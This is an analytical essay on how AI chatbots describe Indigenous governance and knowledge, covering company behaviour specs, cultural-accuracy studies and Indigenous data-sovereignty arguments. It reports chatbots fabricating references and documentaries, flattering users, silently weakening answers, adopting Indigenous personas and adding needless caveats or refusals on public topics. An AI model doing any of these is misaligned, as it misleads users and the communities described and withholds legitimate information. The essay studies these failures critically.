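OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models actually do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (version online in June 2026) opens by warning that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. The rules are therefore evidence of what each company wants, but finding out what a model does still requires testing it. The rules below are general, and applying them to Indigenous traditions takes some interpretation.

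Anthropic and OpenAI both discourage needless caveats. Anthropic does not want Claude to add "excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats", lecture people who have not asked for ethical guidance, or talk down to them about what they can handle. It calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as a breach of honesty. OpenAI says, for example, that a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get the plan, not a list of ethical questions. By either standard, a model asked how a clan mother removes a chief should explain the process without needless caveats.

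Anthropic also objects to giving users a weaker version of what they requested without telling them. ChatGPT's mislabelled Acknowledgement would have broken that rule if Claude had written it. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's own rules, because they include one against sycophancy.

Anthropic also tells Claude not to try to create false impressions by any means, including "technically true statements" and "selective emphasis". A romantic summary of sumak kawsay that mentions only harmony would give this kind of false impression. But the rule is about trying to mislead, and a model can write a lopsided summary unintentionally because its sources are lopsided.

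**Contested subjects.** Anthropic wants Claude to discuss the arguments on hot-button political issues but, by default, to keep its own opinions to itself. OpenAI's default is objectivity, which a user can change only with an explicit instruction. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version. They include a rule to present "perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and a rule that no topic is off limits beyond the safety rules.

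These rules suit the argument over the Treaty of Waitangi fairly well. A model can set out the Waitangi Tribunal's finding and the reply from Hobson's Pledge, or make the best case for either if the user wants it. The rules suit sumak kawsay less well, because views fit on one spectrum only if they answer the same question. A model could present every position from rapid growth to strict conservation and still leave out Viteri Gualinga, who rejected the idea of development that all those positions depend on. OpenAI concedes that a line in the Spec about fulfilling requests from anywhere on the opinion spectrum is open to many interpretations.

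OpenAI also applies its objectivity rule across languages. Its *Our approach to localization* states that adapting a model to a country may change its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". A user who asks about the Treaty in Māori should therefore get the same facts as one who asks in English. This protects both users from an account written to flatter local readers. But the rule conflicts with some researchers' view that a response should fit the norms the user's language implies. It also assumes that someone can decide what a fair balance is, when people dispute even which text of the Treaty to start from.

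**Answering within a framework.** Anthropic considers it honest for Claude to answer a question within a framework that is clear from context. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can ask about that separately. By the same reasoning, a model can write that the deaths at Whakaari made the sea tapu and that the iwi closed it with a rāhui, without putting "Māori believe" in front of every clause. The case is stronger for rāhui than for tarot, because rāhui are part of tikanga, which New Zealand's highest court recognises as relevant to the common law.

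**Personas.** Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from "performative" ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. Claude does not lie when it plays a role the user has requested, so its honesty rules would allow it to answer "as an Indigenous person". Its separate rules on avoiding harm require it to consider third parties as well as the user.

That distinction depends on both sides knowing about the performance. The person who typed the prompt on the McMaster University page knew, but someone who came across the merged answer in a school handout would not. Neither the handout's readers nor the people it describes took part in the conversation.

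Businesses that build products on Claude may give it a persona with its own name and personality, but Anthropic does not let them make it claim to be human when a user directly and sincerely asks. A tourist company could presumably create a guide with a Māori name, though Claude would have to admit to being an AI if a visitor sincerely asked. It is less clear whether the guide could say it was Māori, but Anthropic also prohibits deception that users would object to, and many users would object to that claim.

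*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's hope that people across ethical traditions will recognise Claude as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". The aim is sensible but hard to check, because people within one tradition disagree about what respect requires. For example, Annette Sykes and the judges in Ellis v R could read the same careful answer about tikanga in state courts and disagree about whether it was respectful.

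### Restricted knowledge and public institutions

A community may limit who can perform a ceremony, recite a genealogy or tell a particular story, and La Trobe University stresses the protocols that govern such sharing in its account of the lesson-planning research. A model that warns that a ceremony is sacred and then prints the words discloses them as fully as it would without the warning. Only leaving the words out protects them, so for restricted material, refusing and giving a reason is better than adding a respectful introduction.

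Caveats help more where the model is likely to be wrong. A caveat that Copilot could not produce reliable phrases in an Aboriginal language would have prevented its worst mistake. A similar caveat would help with Plains Cree, judging by the invented verbs Arppe found.

Information about Indigenous government is mostly public. The Haudenosaunee Confederacy publishes an account of its own council, New Zealand's courts publish their judgments on tikanga, and anyone can read Ecuador's constitution. When a model answers questions about these institutions with expressions of respect and a suggestion to consult the community, it protects nothing and treats Indigenous government as too delicate to analyse.

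Models don't treat European constitutions this way. Someone who asks how Germany's parliament can remove a chancellor expects to learn that it must elect a successor by majority vote. It wouldn't help to add that Germans hold many views and that the user should speak to one. Someone who asks how the Haudenosaunee remove a chief deserves an equally direct answer that covers the warnings, the antlers and the women's role. An informed answer would also include a useful caveat, that Parker's text and the confederacy's current account differ on who takes the antlers.

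Some inequality in warnings is fair. Far more has been written about Germany's constitution, so a model is less likely to get it wrong, and a warning about a less documented institution may be accurate. The warning should accompany the specific claim that is in doubt. A model can state firmly that the Grand Council has fifty titles and be much more tentative about the year it first met. A general disclaimer at the top of the answer makes both claims look equally doubtful.

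The published examples show more misplaced confidence than excessive caution. ChatGPT invented documentaries and agreed to play the role of an Indigenous person when asked. The closest example of excessive caution is its warning to Taiuru about generalisations, which he welcomed. But these researchers were looking for misrepresentation and had little reason to report bland answers, so empty caution could be common without appearing in their work.

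A model that seems to defer to Indigenous people can also leave out their views. Ani Mikaere has argued that women had mana before colonisation and that colonists recast it as a male quality, and Sykes has criticised the use of tikanga in state courts. Māori scholars already debate in public whether tikanga treats women fairly and whether judges should apply it. If a user asks either question and the model replies only that it is a matter for Māori, the answer omits what Māori have said about it.

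## Why do models' descriptions take this form?

A romantic or generic description of tikanga could come from the model's training text, a failure to use what it learned, the language of the prompt, post-training, or a combination of these. Researchers have studied these causes mostly on other subjects, such as archaeology and Indian festivals, so applying their results to Indigenous governance takes some inference.

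### The supply of text

Models learn best what their training text repeats often. Outsiders have written much of the published material on all three traditions. Some knowledge is shared only orally, and communities restrict access to some of the rest. Copyright probably matters too. Parker's 1916 text of the Great Law is free to copy and has been online for years, while Gibson's longer version is in an academic book from 1992. Training text therefore likely contains far more of Parker's numbered articles than of Gibson's narrative.

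A 2025 study in the journal Publications examined where chatbots' scholarly references come from. In an earlier test, in 2023, about 58% of the references ChatGPT 3.5 gave on archaeological theory, heritage management, Australian archaeology and Pacific archaeology did not exist. In February 2025, three newer chatbots were asked for 50 references on each subject. ChatGPT-4o invented 10% and DeepSeek 7%, but ScholarGPT, a version of ChatGPT for academics, invented 26%. The rate also varied by subject. ChatGPT-4o invented 2% of its references on archaeological theory and 16% of those on Australian archaeology.

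The article found that Wikipedia or a sister project such as Wikidata cited every genuine reference from ChatGPT 3.5. Its conclusion extends this finding to the newer chatbots. A larger share of ChatGPT 3.5's references were also genuine on subjects that Wikipedia covers at greater length.

The study tested whether the chatbots had learned from the works themselves. It asked them to fill in one missing word, usually a name, in sentences from three books, including *Dark Emu*, Bruce Pascoe's book about Aboriginal farming before colonisation. The chatbots supplied the right word between 24% and 43% of the time, and some answers could be guessed from the context. In a sentence comparing Polynesian scholars with their "Mesoamerican" colleagues, all three versions of ChatGPT filled the gap left by "Mesoamerican" with "Western". The study concluded that the books had not been in the training data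 and that the chatbots relied on secondary sources, mainly Wikipedia.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Wikipedia cites well-known works, but so do reading lists and other articles, so the model could have learned a reference from those instead. A model can also train on a book and still fail to reproduce a particular name from it, especially if the book appeared only once in the data. It is safer to conclude only that three of the four chatbots invented more references on Australian and Pacific archaeology than on archaeological theory. The exception, ScholarGPT, invented the most references on heritage management, and about as few on Australian archaeology as on theory.

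A shortage of text also can't explain every narrow answer. *MAKIEval* had models write about people from 19 countries. In one set of 500 English answers about books and the United States, 499 named *To Kill a Mockingbird*, even though there is plenty of writing in English about other American books. Similarly, the models in Rivas's audit had evidently learned the critique of development, because they explained it when asked.

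### Correct answers, faulty stories

Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, tested whether models make cultural mistakes because they lack the relevant knowledge. They worked in India, in four steps:

1. Twenty-four people from different regions read stories by GPT-4 and marked what misrepresented their culture. The researchers sorted these comments into seven types of fault, including clichés, oversimplification and factual errors.
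2. Six models, among them GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 540 stories in English and 13 Indian languages. Each was set in a place that one of 108 annotators knew from living there.
3. The annotators marked 2,925 faults. They found at least one in 88% of the stories, and the average was 5.4 per story.
4. The researchers turned the faults into 1,683 separate questions, had people check them, and put them to the same models.

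For example, one story put the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a Manipuri war hero, at the Polo Ground. The annotator pointed out that it stands at the Khongjom War Memorial, and the question became "Where is the statue of Paona Brajabashi located in Manipur?"

On average, the models answered 77% of the English questions correctly and 60% of those in Indian languages. They did about as well on questions drawn from their own mistakes, scoring from 71% to 87% in English. So a model could usually answer a question about something it had got wrong in a story.

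Some of the faults closely resemble those in descriptions of Indigenous peoples. One story used "rangoli", a term known across India, for floor art that people in Kolkata call "alpana". In another, people in Kathmandu, Nepal, bartered apples for grain, and a reader asked whether the story was set in the Middle Ages.

The gap between questions and stories also has a more ordinary explanation. A question directs the model to a single fact, while a story of about 1,000 words requires hundreds of choices that nobody has pointed out. Human writers also make mistakes that they would correct if someone asked about them. Some of the questions were also easy. About 43% of the English ones were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and some only asked which of two sentences contained a cliché. One story prompt described a tourist who encounters "unfamiliar traditions", which invites exotic detail. Bhagat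 and colleagues leave the reason for the gap to future research.

They also found that a model can avoid mistakes by being vague. Llama 3.3 made the fewest mistakes, 3.5 per story, but its stories also had the fewest references to local details such as food, clothing and customs, about 46 each. A model that describes Māori government only as respectful of elders and the land avoids mistakes in the same way. But a model can be specific without making many more mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories had about 87 such references and 3.9 mistakes each.

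For Indigenous traditions, this would mean that a good score on factual questions is weak evidence that a model describes them well. A model might correctly answer that clan mothers can have a chief removed, then leave clan mothers out when a user asks how the Haudenosaunee govern themselves. The gap Rivas found between explaining sumak kawsay and proposing policies for it may be a related failure.

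### The language of the prompt

Asking a model about tikanga in Māori might improve its answer, because Māori writers discuss tikanga in its own terms in that language. It might also make the answer worse, because the model may understand Māori poorly. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects by giving about 80 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages.

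They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability (θ) and the question's difficulty (b):

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

They estimated each model's ability separately for each language and type of question, then calculated three gaps:

- **General gap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on questions that need no local knowledge
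- **Local gap:** the same difference on questions about the local culture
- **Knowledge gap:** the local gap minus the general gap

The general gap measures how much worse a model handles the language itself. Subtracting it should leave any advantage that the local language has for local knowledge.

| Amount of text and data available | Languages | General gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
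| Least | Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Less | Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| More | Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Most | Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

The average general gap was −0.79, which would reduce a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% in English to about 31% in the local language. On local questions, the penalty for using the local language was much smaller, and models did better in Chinese and French than in English. The knowledge gap favored the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. Even without the correction, recent commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered most local questions better in the local language.

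Translation could explain some of this advantage. The general questions came from a collection translated from English, while the local questions were written in the local language and Claude translated them into English. A question may be easier in its original wording, or a model may have seen the original during training. Either effect would produce a positive knowledge gap. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the English translations, which reduces the first effect but not the second.

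Some results in *MAKIEval* point the other way. Seven models wrote short texts about everyday life in 13 languages, and software counted the foods, books, clothes and similar items they mentioned. When the prompt named a country, using English produced the largest increase in items from that country in nearly every case. Prompts in the country's own language produced slightly more variety, averaging 26.5 different items against 23.6, but with many exceptions. The models were mostly older and smaller than the commercial ones Zhang's group tested, and writing a short text is a different task from choosing among four answers.

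The closest evidence on sumak kawsay comes from tests in Spanish. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) reports that models answered questions about Latin American culture better in Spanish or Portuguese than in machine-translated English. But all the models did even better on questions about Spain. Using Spanish therefore helps, but models don't know all Spanish-speaking cultures equally well.

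Neither Zhang's group nor *MAKIEval* included Kichwa, te reo Māori (the Māori language) or Mohawk, and there may be no published test of this kind in any of them. If the trend in the table continues, the general penalty in these languages would be larger than in Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers. *MAKIEval* dropped Hausa and Yoruba, which also have many speakers, because the open models' replies were often unrelated to the prompt. Zhang's group excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, and by that rule many models might not qualify for a test in Mohawk.

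The advantage for local knowledge may not carry over either, since it presumably depends on a model having seen text about the subject in the language of the prompt. Te reo Māori has a large written record, including nineteenth-century newspapers, so models may have seen relevant text in it. Far less Kichwa or Mohawk text is available online. A person who speaks one of these languages could ask in that language and again in English or Spanish, then compare the content of the replies. For anyone else, a reply in Mohawk is risky because they can't detect invented words like those Arppe found in Plains Cree.

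### Post-training that rewards agreeable prose

Post-training relies partly on people's ratings. A rater who knows nothing about tikanga can judge whether an answer is clear, polite and balanced, but not whether it describes the wrong hapū or leaves out a dispute among Māori lawyers. Warm, general prose would therefore score well, and a model would learn to write it.

Some evidence on other subjects fits this account. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes preferred a persuasive, flattering answer to a correct one. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that training on human preferences narrowed the range of a model's output compared with training on example answers alone. This could help explain why a model names one American novel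 499 times.

The explanation for models' descriptions of Indigenous government is still a conjecture. Alterator and colleagues saw ChatGPT praise a teacher's request for a Welcome to Country while getting the protocol wrong, but they could observe only its answers, not its training. Rivas attributes the differences between Claude and the other two models to post-training, though the companies also used different pretraining data. The pleasant tone might come from pretraining, since tourist brochures, development agencies and school websites often describe Indigenous peoples in similar terms. If post-training is responsible, the result is contrary to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, which discourage flattery.

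A direct test would compare a model before and after post-training. Developers of open models often publish both versions, and Zhang's group used both where they could. But multiple-choice scores don't show whether post-training made an answer about the Haudenosaunee more flattering or less specific.

### Correctable, or built into the technology?

Many researchers treat these faults as a bias that better data and training can reduce. The fall in ChatGPT's rate of invented references, from 58% to 10% in about two years, supports this view. Zhang's group also examined five models that developers had adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. All five answered local questions better in the local language than in English, which general models on average did not. The knowledge gap grew for Greek and Polish but shrank slightly for Persian and Arabic. For Persian and Arabic, then, the extra training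 seems to have improved the models' command of the language more than their access to local knowledge.

Uzor and colleagues found similarly mixed results when people scored eight models' written answers about Igbo culture. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored five times as high on cultural knowledge as the next best model, so the faults must vary in severity between models. But AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, did no better than several general models. Better knowledge also doesn't guarantee an accurate description, since *TALES* found that a model can have the knowledge and still write a misleading story.

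Other researchers regard such biases as structural features of generative AI, not errors that developers can simply correct. According to the University of Kentucky's summary of *The Silicon Gaze*, Francisco Kerche and Mark Graham of Oxford and Matthew Zook, a geographer at Kentucky, put 20.3 million queries to ChatGPT. Asked where people are smarter, ChatGPT ranked almost all low-income countries at the bottom. The researchers say the causes include averaging, the repetition of familiar tropes, and training on centuries of uneven record-keeping, which favors places with more coverage in English.

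That audit measured a bias thoroughly but did not test whether changing the model would remove it. Its questions also pushed ChatGPT to rank places on qualities such as intelligence and beauty, whereas a request to explain the Grand Council does not call for a ranking. "Structural" can also mean two things here. If the fault comes from an unequal written record, training models on a better one should reduce it, although changing the record would be slow and some communities may not want to supply the text. If it comes from predicting likely words, better text would not remove it, because the model would still favour the most common way of describing a people. Rivas comes close to the second view, predicting that assimilation would persist even in open models that communities train further on their own texts.

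Experiments that change one thing at a time could separate these explanations:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of text | Add more writing by the community's own authors to the training data | Procedures and internal disagreements appear without a special prompt |
| Failure to use knowledge | Have the same model list relevant facts before it writes | The description includes facts it otherwise leaves out |
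| Prompt language | Ask in another language that the model handles well | The content changes, and not only the wording |
| Post-training | Compare the model before and after post-training | Flattering or vague prose appears mainly afterwards |

The most useful test would be to train a model on plenty of Kichwa authors' work and also reward specific answers in post-training. If the model then answered ordinary questions about sumak kawsay in ways that kept its authors' disagreements and applied their ideas to policy proposals, the strong claim that the technology makes such answers impossible would be wrong. The test should use ordinary questions because Rivas already found that models can reason within an Indigenous framework when the prompt states it.

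If the faults persisted after all these changes, the claim would be more credible, though a different method might still succeed. The researchers would also need human writers to answer the same questions from the same texts and at the same length. If those writers oversimplified sumak kawsay just as much, the cause would be the difficulty of summarising a disputed idea rather than something specific to language models.

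## What do Indigenous data-sovereignty principles say against models speaking for a people?

Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern data from and about them. On this view, training a model on Kichwa authors' work without consent would be wrong even if it improved the model's answers. The same idea supports a stronger objection, that a model should not speak for these peoples at all.

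### Where the idea came from

For generations, researchers and officials collected information about First Nations in Canada, usually without giving the communities any control over it. In the 1990s First Nations responded with four principles known as OCAP. Ownership means a First Nation collectively owns information about itself. Control covers every stage of research about the community. Access means its members can see the information wherever others keep it, and possession means the nation physically holds the data. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre, control also extends to how others interpret and share information, and each nation expresses the principles in its own way.

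Article 31 of the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge" and cultural expressions, including oral traditions and literatures, along with intellectual property in them. It does not mention data. In 2016 the Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai and her Australian colleague John Taylor edited *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, which did much to spread the term. In *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020), Carroll, Garba and colleagues note that non-Indigenous governments and institutions hold most Indigenous data, so Indigenous peoples need a part in running other people's databases as well as their own.

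The scope of the right depends on what counts as Indigenous data. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the Human Rights Council, opens by defining it very broadly, as data, information or knowledge in any format that is "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples". That definition would cover Wood's mocking essay on the seventh generation and every chatbot reply about tikanga. Later the study defines data sovereignty more narrowly, as a right over data that derive from Indigenous peoples and concern their membership, knowledge systems, customs or territories. A recording of a chief reciting the Great Law fits both definitions, but an outsider's essay about the Great Law clearly fits only the broad one.

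### CARE and FAIR

In 2018 Indigenous researchers and their allies met in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft principles for use worldwide. They compared Indigenous frameworks, including OCAP, with mainstream ones and decided that the mainstream ones already covered the technical qualities of data, so they concentrated on people and purpose. The result was the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019). Each of the four principles has three sub-principles, which the UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* also sets out.

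| Principle | Main idea | Sub-principles |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples should gain from the data | Inclusive development and innovation; improved governance and citizen engagement; equitable outcomes |
| Authority to control | They should govern the data | Recognising rights and interests; data for governance; governance of data |
| Responsibility | People who use the data owe something to those it came from | Positive relationships; expanding capability and capacity; Indigenous languages and worldviews |
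| Ethics | Their rights and wellbeing come first at every stage | Minimising harm and maximising benefit; justice; future use |

The name is a response to FAIR, a set of principles for open scientific data that Mark Wilkinson and colleagues published in 2016. FAIR data are findable, accessible, interoperable (different computer systems can combine them) and reusable. A library could make a scan of Parker's 1916 text of the Great Law meet all four standards without speaking to any Haudenosaunee people. It would only have to catalogue the scan under a permanent identifier, let people download it in a standard format and attach a clear licence.

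The alliance's *Overview of the CARE Principles* objects that frameworks like FAIR encourage more data sharing while ignoring history and differences in power. CARE's drafters still accept FAIR. Carroll and colleagues want people who hold Indigenous data to "Be FAIR and CARE" and to share it on Indigenous terms.

### A student asks about the Great Law

If a student asks a chat assistant how the Great Law of Peace works and it answers from its training data, would that satisfy the CARE principles?

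Collective benefit requires that the Haudenosaunee gain something, as well as the student and the company. They may gain a little when their neighbours learn that the Grand Council still meets, and Haudenosaunee students can use the assistant too. But CARE concerns benefits that a system's designers plan for, and these gains from a general-purpose model are mostly accidental. The company could do more by paying for texts or funding language teaching.

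Authority to control is much harder to satisfy. The University of Auckland's *CARE principles for Indigenous data* states that Indigenous governing bodies should be able to determine how their peoples, lands and knowledge appear in data, which is its closest wording to a right over descriptions. For the student's question, a Haudenosaunee body would decide whether developers could train on each version of the law, and on what conditions. Developers who gathered the text without asking anyone cannot meet that requirement afterwards, but they could still accept rules about output, such as a request from the Grand Council that the model not recite the words of the condolence ceremony. The UN Expert Mechanism, drawing on a talk by Kukutai, explains that companies can adopt Indigenous data governance, but only a people can exercise its own sovereignty.

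Responsibility falls on the developer, since a model cannot maintain a relationship with a community. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* states that those who work with the data must share how they use it to support self-determination and collective benefit. A developer could publish this, but would need to know what Haudenosaunee material it had used. The part of the principles about language and worldview is easier to follow, because a model can call the law Kayanerenkó:wa, explain that the word for peace also means health, and avoid Parker's title "Lords".

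CARE's Ethics principle requires Indigenous peoples themselves to judge the benefits and harms. The CARE text also warns against portraying them in terms of deficit, or what they supposedly lack. An answer about the Haudenosaunee can include the seventeenth-century wars without breaching this, provided it covers other things too. The rule on future use is a more practical obstacle. According to Imperial College London's *Introducing the CARE Principles*, the information attached to data should record its origin, purpose, limits and consent. A model usually can't trace a sentence about the clan mothers to Newhouse, Gibson or a school website. An assistant that searches the web can link to the page it used, but the link doesn't show whether anyone consented.

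Carroll and colleagues require a process to address all the CARE principles. A general-purpose model fails that standard, mainly on authority to control, and so would many public libraries that lend Parker's book. The drafters meant CARE as high-level guidance for research, government and institutions that hold data. It is far better suited to judging how a company acquired its training text than to judging a model's paragraph about the Grand Council.

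### The objection, step by step

None of these documents contains a complete argument against models describing Indigenous peoples. One can be put together from them:

1. A people has authority over knowledge of itself.
2. A model's fluent account competes with that authority.
3. The people did not consent to the account and cannot correct it.
4. Therefore the model should not give the account, or at least not in the people's voice.

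The argument runs together three things that a developer could do separately.

| Activity | Example | What the principles cover |
|---|---|---|
| Using a people's data | Training on a recording of a Haudenosaunee chief | Covered directly by OCAP and CARE |
| Describing the people | Explaining how the two sides of the council reach agreement | Covered only under the broadest definition of Indigenous data |
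| Speaking as the people | "We Haudenosaunee believe ..." | Not named, but close to the right to control cultural expressions |

Each premise needs testing separately against training on a people's texts, describing its institutions, and speaking in its voice, because a company could do one of these acceptably and another badly. It could pay for every text it used and still produce a persona that offended the people who sold the texts. It could also describe the Grand Council accurately after training on texts it had no right to take.

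### Does a people have authority over knowledge of itself?

"Authority" can mean knowing something best or having the right to decide it. The Haudenosaunee have both kinds of authority over their own law, because their chiefs and clan mothers know how it works and nobody else may amend it. Neither kind implies a right to decide what other people write about that law.

Nations don't normally have the right to decide who may explain their government. A Brazilian professor doesn't need Canada's permission to explain its constitution, even if the explanation is badly wrong. The Haudenosaunee Confederacy considers itself a government among governments, and its published account of its council is as open to discussion as Ecuador's constitution or a New Zealand court judgment. Citizens need to be free to describe and criticise the rules that govern them. A rule that only approved people may explain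 Indigenous governments would also protect those governments from criticism by their own members.

Supporters of the objection have a good answer to the comparison with Canada. Canada has courts, schools and broadcasters to make its own account of its constitution the usual one, while museums and government departments long controlled much of what outsiders read about the Haudenosaunee. No foreign power has removed Canada's parliament, but Canada removed the hereditary council at Grand River. If both sides are equally free to describe each other, the side with more publishers benefits. This is a strong reason to give Haudenosaunee accounts priority, but a weaker reason to prohibit others.

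The Great Law is also more than a public constitution. In Bhattacharjee's *Indigenous data stewardship stands against extractivist AI*, David Gaertner of the University of British Columbia follows the scholar Angela Haas in treating wampum belts as a technology for recording alliances and political relations. Communities maintain these records through memory and performance. On this view, the Haudenosaunee had rules for looking after their data centuries before OCAP, and a model that reproduces the law separates its words from the people responsible for reciting them. This objection applies most strongly to ceremonies and only weakly to the number of chiefs' titles, which the confederacy has put on its website.

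The premise is therefore sound for restricted knowledge and for material that comes directly from a community, but for descriptions of public institutions it supports the community's claim to be heard first.

### Does a model's account compete with the people's own?

Philosophers have examined how someone can end up speaking for a group without its permission. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, distinguish speaking about a group, speaking as a member of it and speaking for it. A person who speaks for a group can commit it to something, as a company spokesperson does. On the usual account, which they set out, the group must intend to make a statement and authorise the speaker, and the speaker must know that it does. No Haudenosaunee council has authorised ChatGPT, so ChatGPT does not speak for the Haudenosaunee in this sense.

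Listeners can treat a speaker as a representative even when the speaker declines that role. Townsend and Lupin discuss Elizabeth Ganter's interviews with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander civil servants in Australia. One of them, Jay, kept telling colleagues to go and ask Aboriginal people, but they continued to take whatever he said as the Indigenous view. He eventually resorted to a blank face. Besides making the speaker uncomfortable, this can harm the community, because officials who think they have already heard from it may not consult it.

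Wendy Salkin's *Speaking for Others* uses the term "audience conferral" for cases where someone becomes an informal representative because an audience treats them as one. Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* gives the example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone else treats as speaking for all Black people. Salkin writes about people and groups, but the idea extends easily to software. If a planner asks a chatbot what the Haudenosaunee would think of a pipeline, and puts the answer in a report instead of writing to the council, the planner has made the chatbot a representative. The chatbot's answer might not include any objection to being used this way.

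Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, or whether students who ask a model are less likely to read Haudenosaunee sources afterwards. An answer that names the confederacy's own account may lead a student to a page they would never have searched for, but a fluent answer without sources gives them no reason to look further.

The competition is clearest when a model speaks as the people. Anna Charlton reports an example from Terri Janke, a Wuthathi and Meriam lawyer who specialises in Indigenous cultural rights. Campaigners in an Australian referendum used AI-generated "Indigenous characters" to argue for a No vote. Real Indigenous people held different views on the referendum and could have spoken for themselves. The characters made the campaign look Indigenous without requiring any Indigenous person to endorse its arguments.

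### Consent and correction

The claim about consent is largely true of training data. In a report for ICT News on a United Nations event, Miacel Spotted Elk writes that companies train ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini on vast amounts of online material, typically without agreement. It is less clear what consent to a description would involve. Biographers and journalists don't need their subjects' consent, though responsible ones ask for comment.

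A developer who wanted consent would have to decide whom to ask. Carroll and colleagues distinguish peoples and nations, who hold the rights, from Indigenous businesses, charities and health organisations, which have an interest but no sovereignty. So hiring an Indigenous consultancy doesn't give a company a nation's permission. But the distinction doesn't settle which body within a nation can give consent. At Grand River, the hereditary and elected councils both claim authority. In Ecuador, a developer who asked for a Kichwa view of oil drilling could hear from Carlos Viteri Gualinga, who chaired the committee that recommended it, or from people in Sarayaku who had fought the Ecuadorian state in court for letting an oil company onto their land.

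The choice would give the developer power over the dispute. Townsend and Lupin describe consultations in Uganda about payments for protecting forests. NGOs divided local people into "communities" of bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders, and invited representatives those people had never authorised. In Nigeria, organisers invited some villagers because they seemed typical. The organisers could then report that they had consulted the communities. An AI company in a hurry could easily do the same. A body that benefited from being chosen might also ask the company to leave out its critics.

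Disagreement about who represents a people still doesn't justify consulting nobody. A developer could consult both Grand River councils, publish what each told it, and have the model attribute contested claims to the council that makes them. This would take longer than signing one agreement, but the developer would not have to decide who governs.

A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot's mistakes are hard to correct. When a news site published a false picture of Donita Large, she could see it, complain and have the publisher take it down. A chatbot's mistake about a clan mother appears in a private conversation that no Haudenosaunee person may ever see. Even if a user reports it, the company may not change the model, and the next user could receive a different mistake. The Haudenosaunee could not recall Parker's book in 1916 either, but they could read it and point to its errors. Communities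 cannot see the answers other users receive from a model. This is a good reason for companies to let communities test the model and report faults, but a weaker reason to stop it from answering altogether.

### What would silence leave?

If a company accepted the conclusion and had its model decline every question about Haudenosaunee government, the student would probably search the web instead and might find Parker's text with Murphy's preface. Outsiders' texts would keep their influence, and the refusal would not help the student tell them from the confederacy's own account. The model would still explain the governments of Canada and the United States, including their versions of the disputes over Haudenosaunee land.

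Vishal Gaikwad, a web developer at the University of Arizona's Indigenous law programme, worries about this kind of silence. In *From Colonial Bots to IndigiAI* (2024), he uses "colonial bots" for systems that conceal injustices against Indigenous peoples and avoid contradicting governments. His concern covers both the present and the future, but he offers no test showing that existing models do this. A policy of not discussing Indigenous government could produce a similar result, even if it were adopted with better intentions.

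Withdrawing data could also make descriptions worse. If Haudenosaunee authors had their books removed from training data to gain more control over how models describe their people, developers could still use Parker's text, Jesuit reports and school websites. The authors would then have less influence on those descriptions.

Supplying the data does not guarantee a better answer. Gaikwad asked his own assistant, which ran on ChatGPT, to list every official visit to Canada by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples. It listed only the 2023 visit, although there had been three. He uploaded the reports of all three, and its answer still focused on the latest. When he gave it a spreadsheet of the visits, it made random errors. It gave the full list only after he rewrote the information as a narrative and told it to use that document first. The experiment involved one early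 assistant and a simple factual question, but it shows that a community could give up its texts and get little in return.

A community keeps its right to withhold data even when using that data would improve a product, just as a person can refuse an interview even if the biography will be less accurate without it. Refusal may also give the community bargaining power. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, is the best-known organisation to have built its own language tools on its own terms.

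*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by researchers from Google and several other organisations, aims to avoid both excluding language communities and extracting data from them. It notes that English made up 93% of GPT-3's training data and supports including more languages, but insists that developers engage with the people who speak a language and not treat it merely as data. It calls for community partnerships and close attention to consent and ownership. Companies can follow this advice when they collect new text, but it is much harder to apply to text a model has already been trained on.

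### Alcoff's four questions

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the feminist philosopher Linda Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote in the first person as Native women. Alcoff writes that a group of Native writers at a 1988 book fair in Montreal asked Cameron to "move over" because her books were disempowering for them, and that Cameron agreed.

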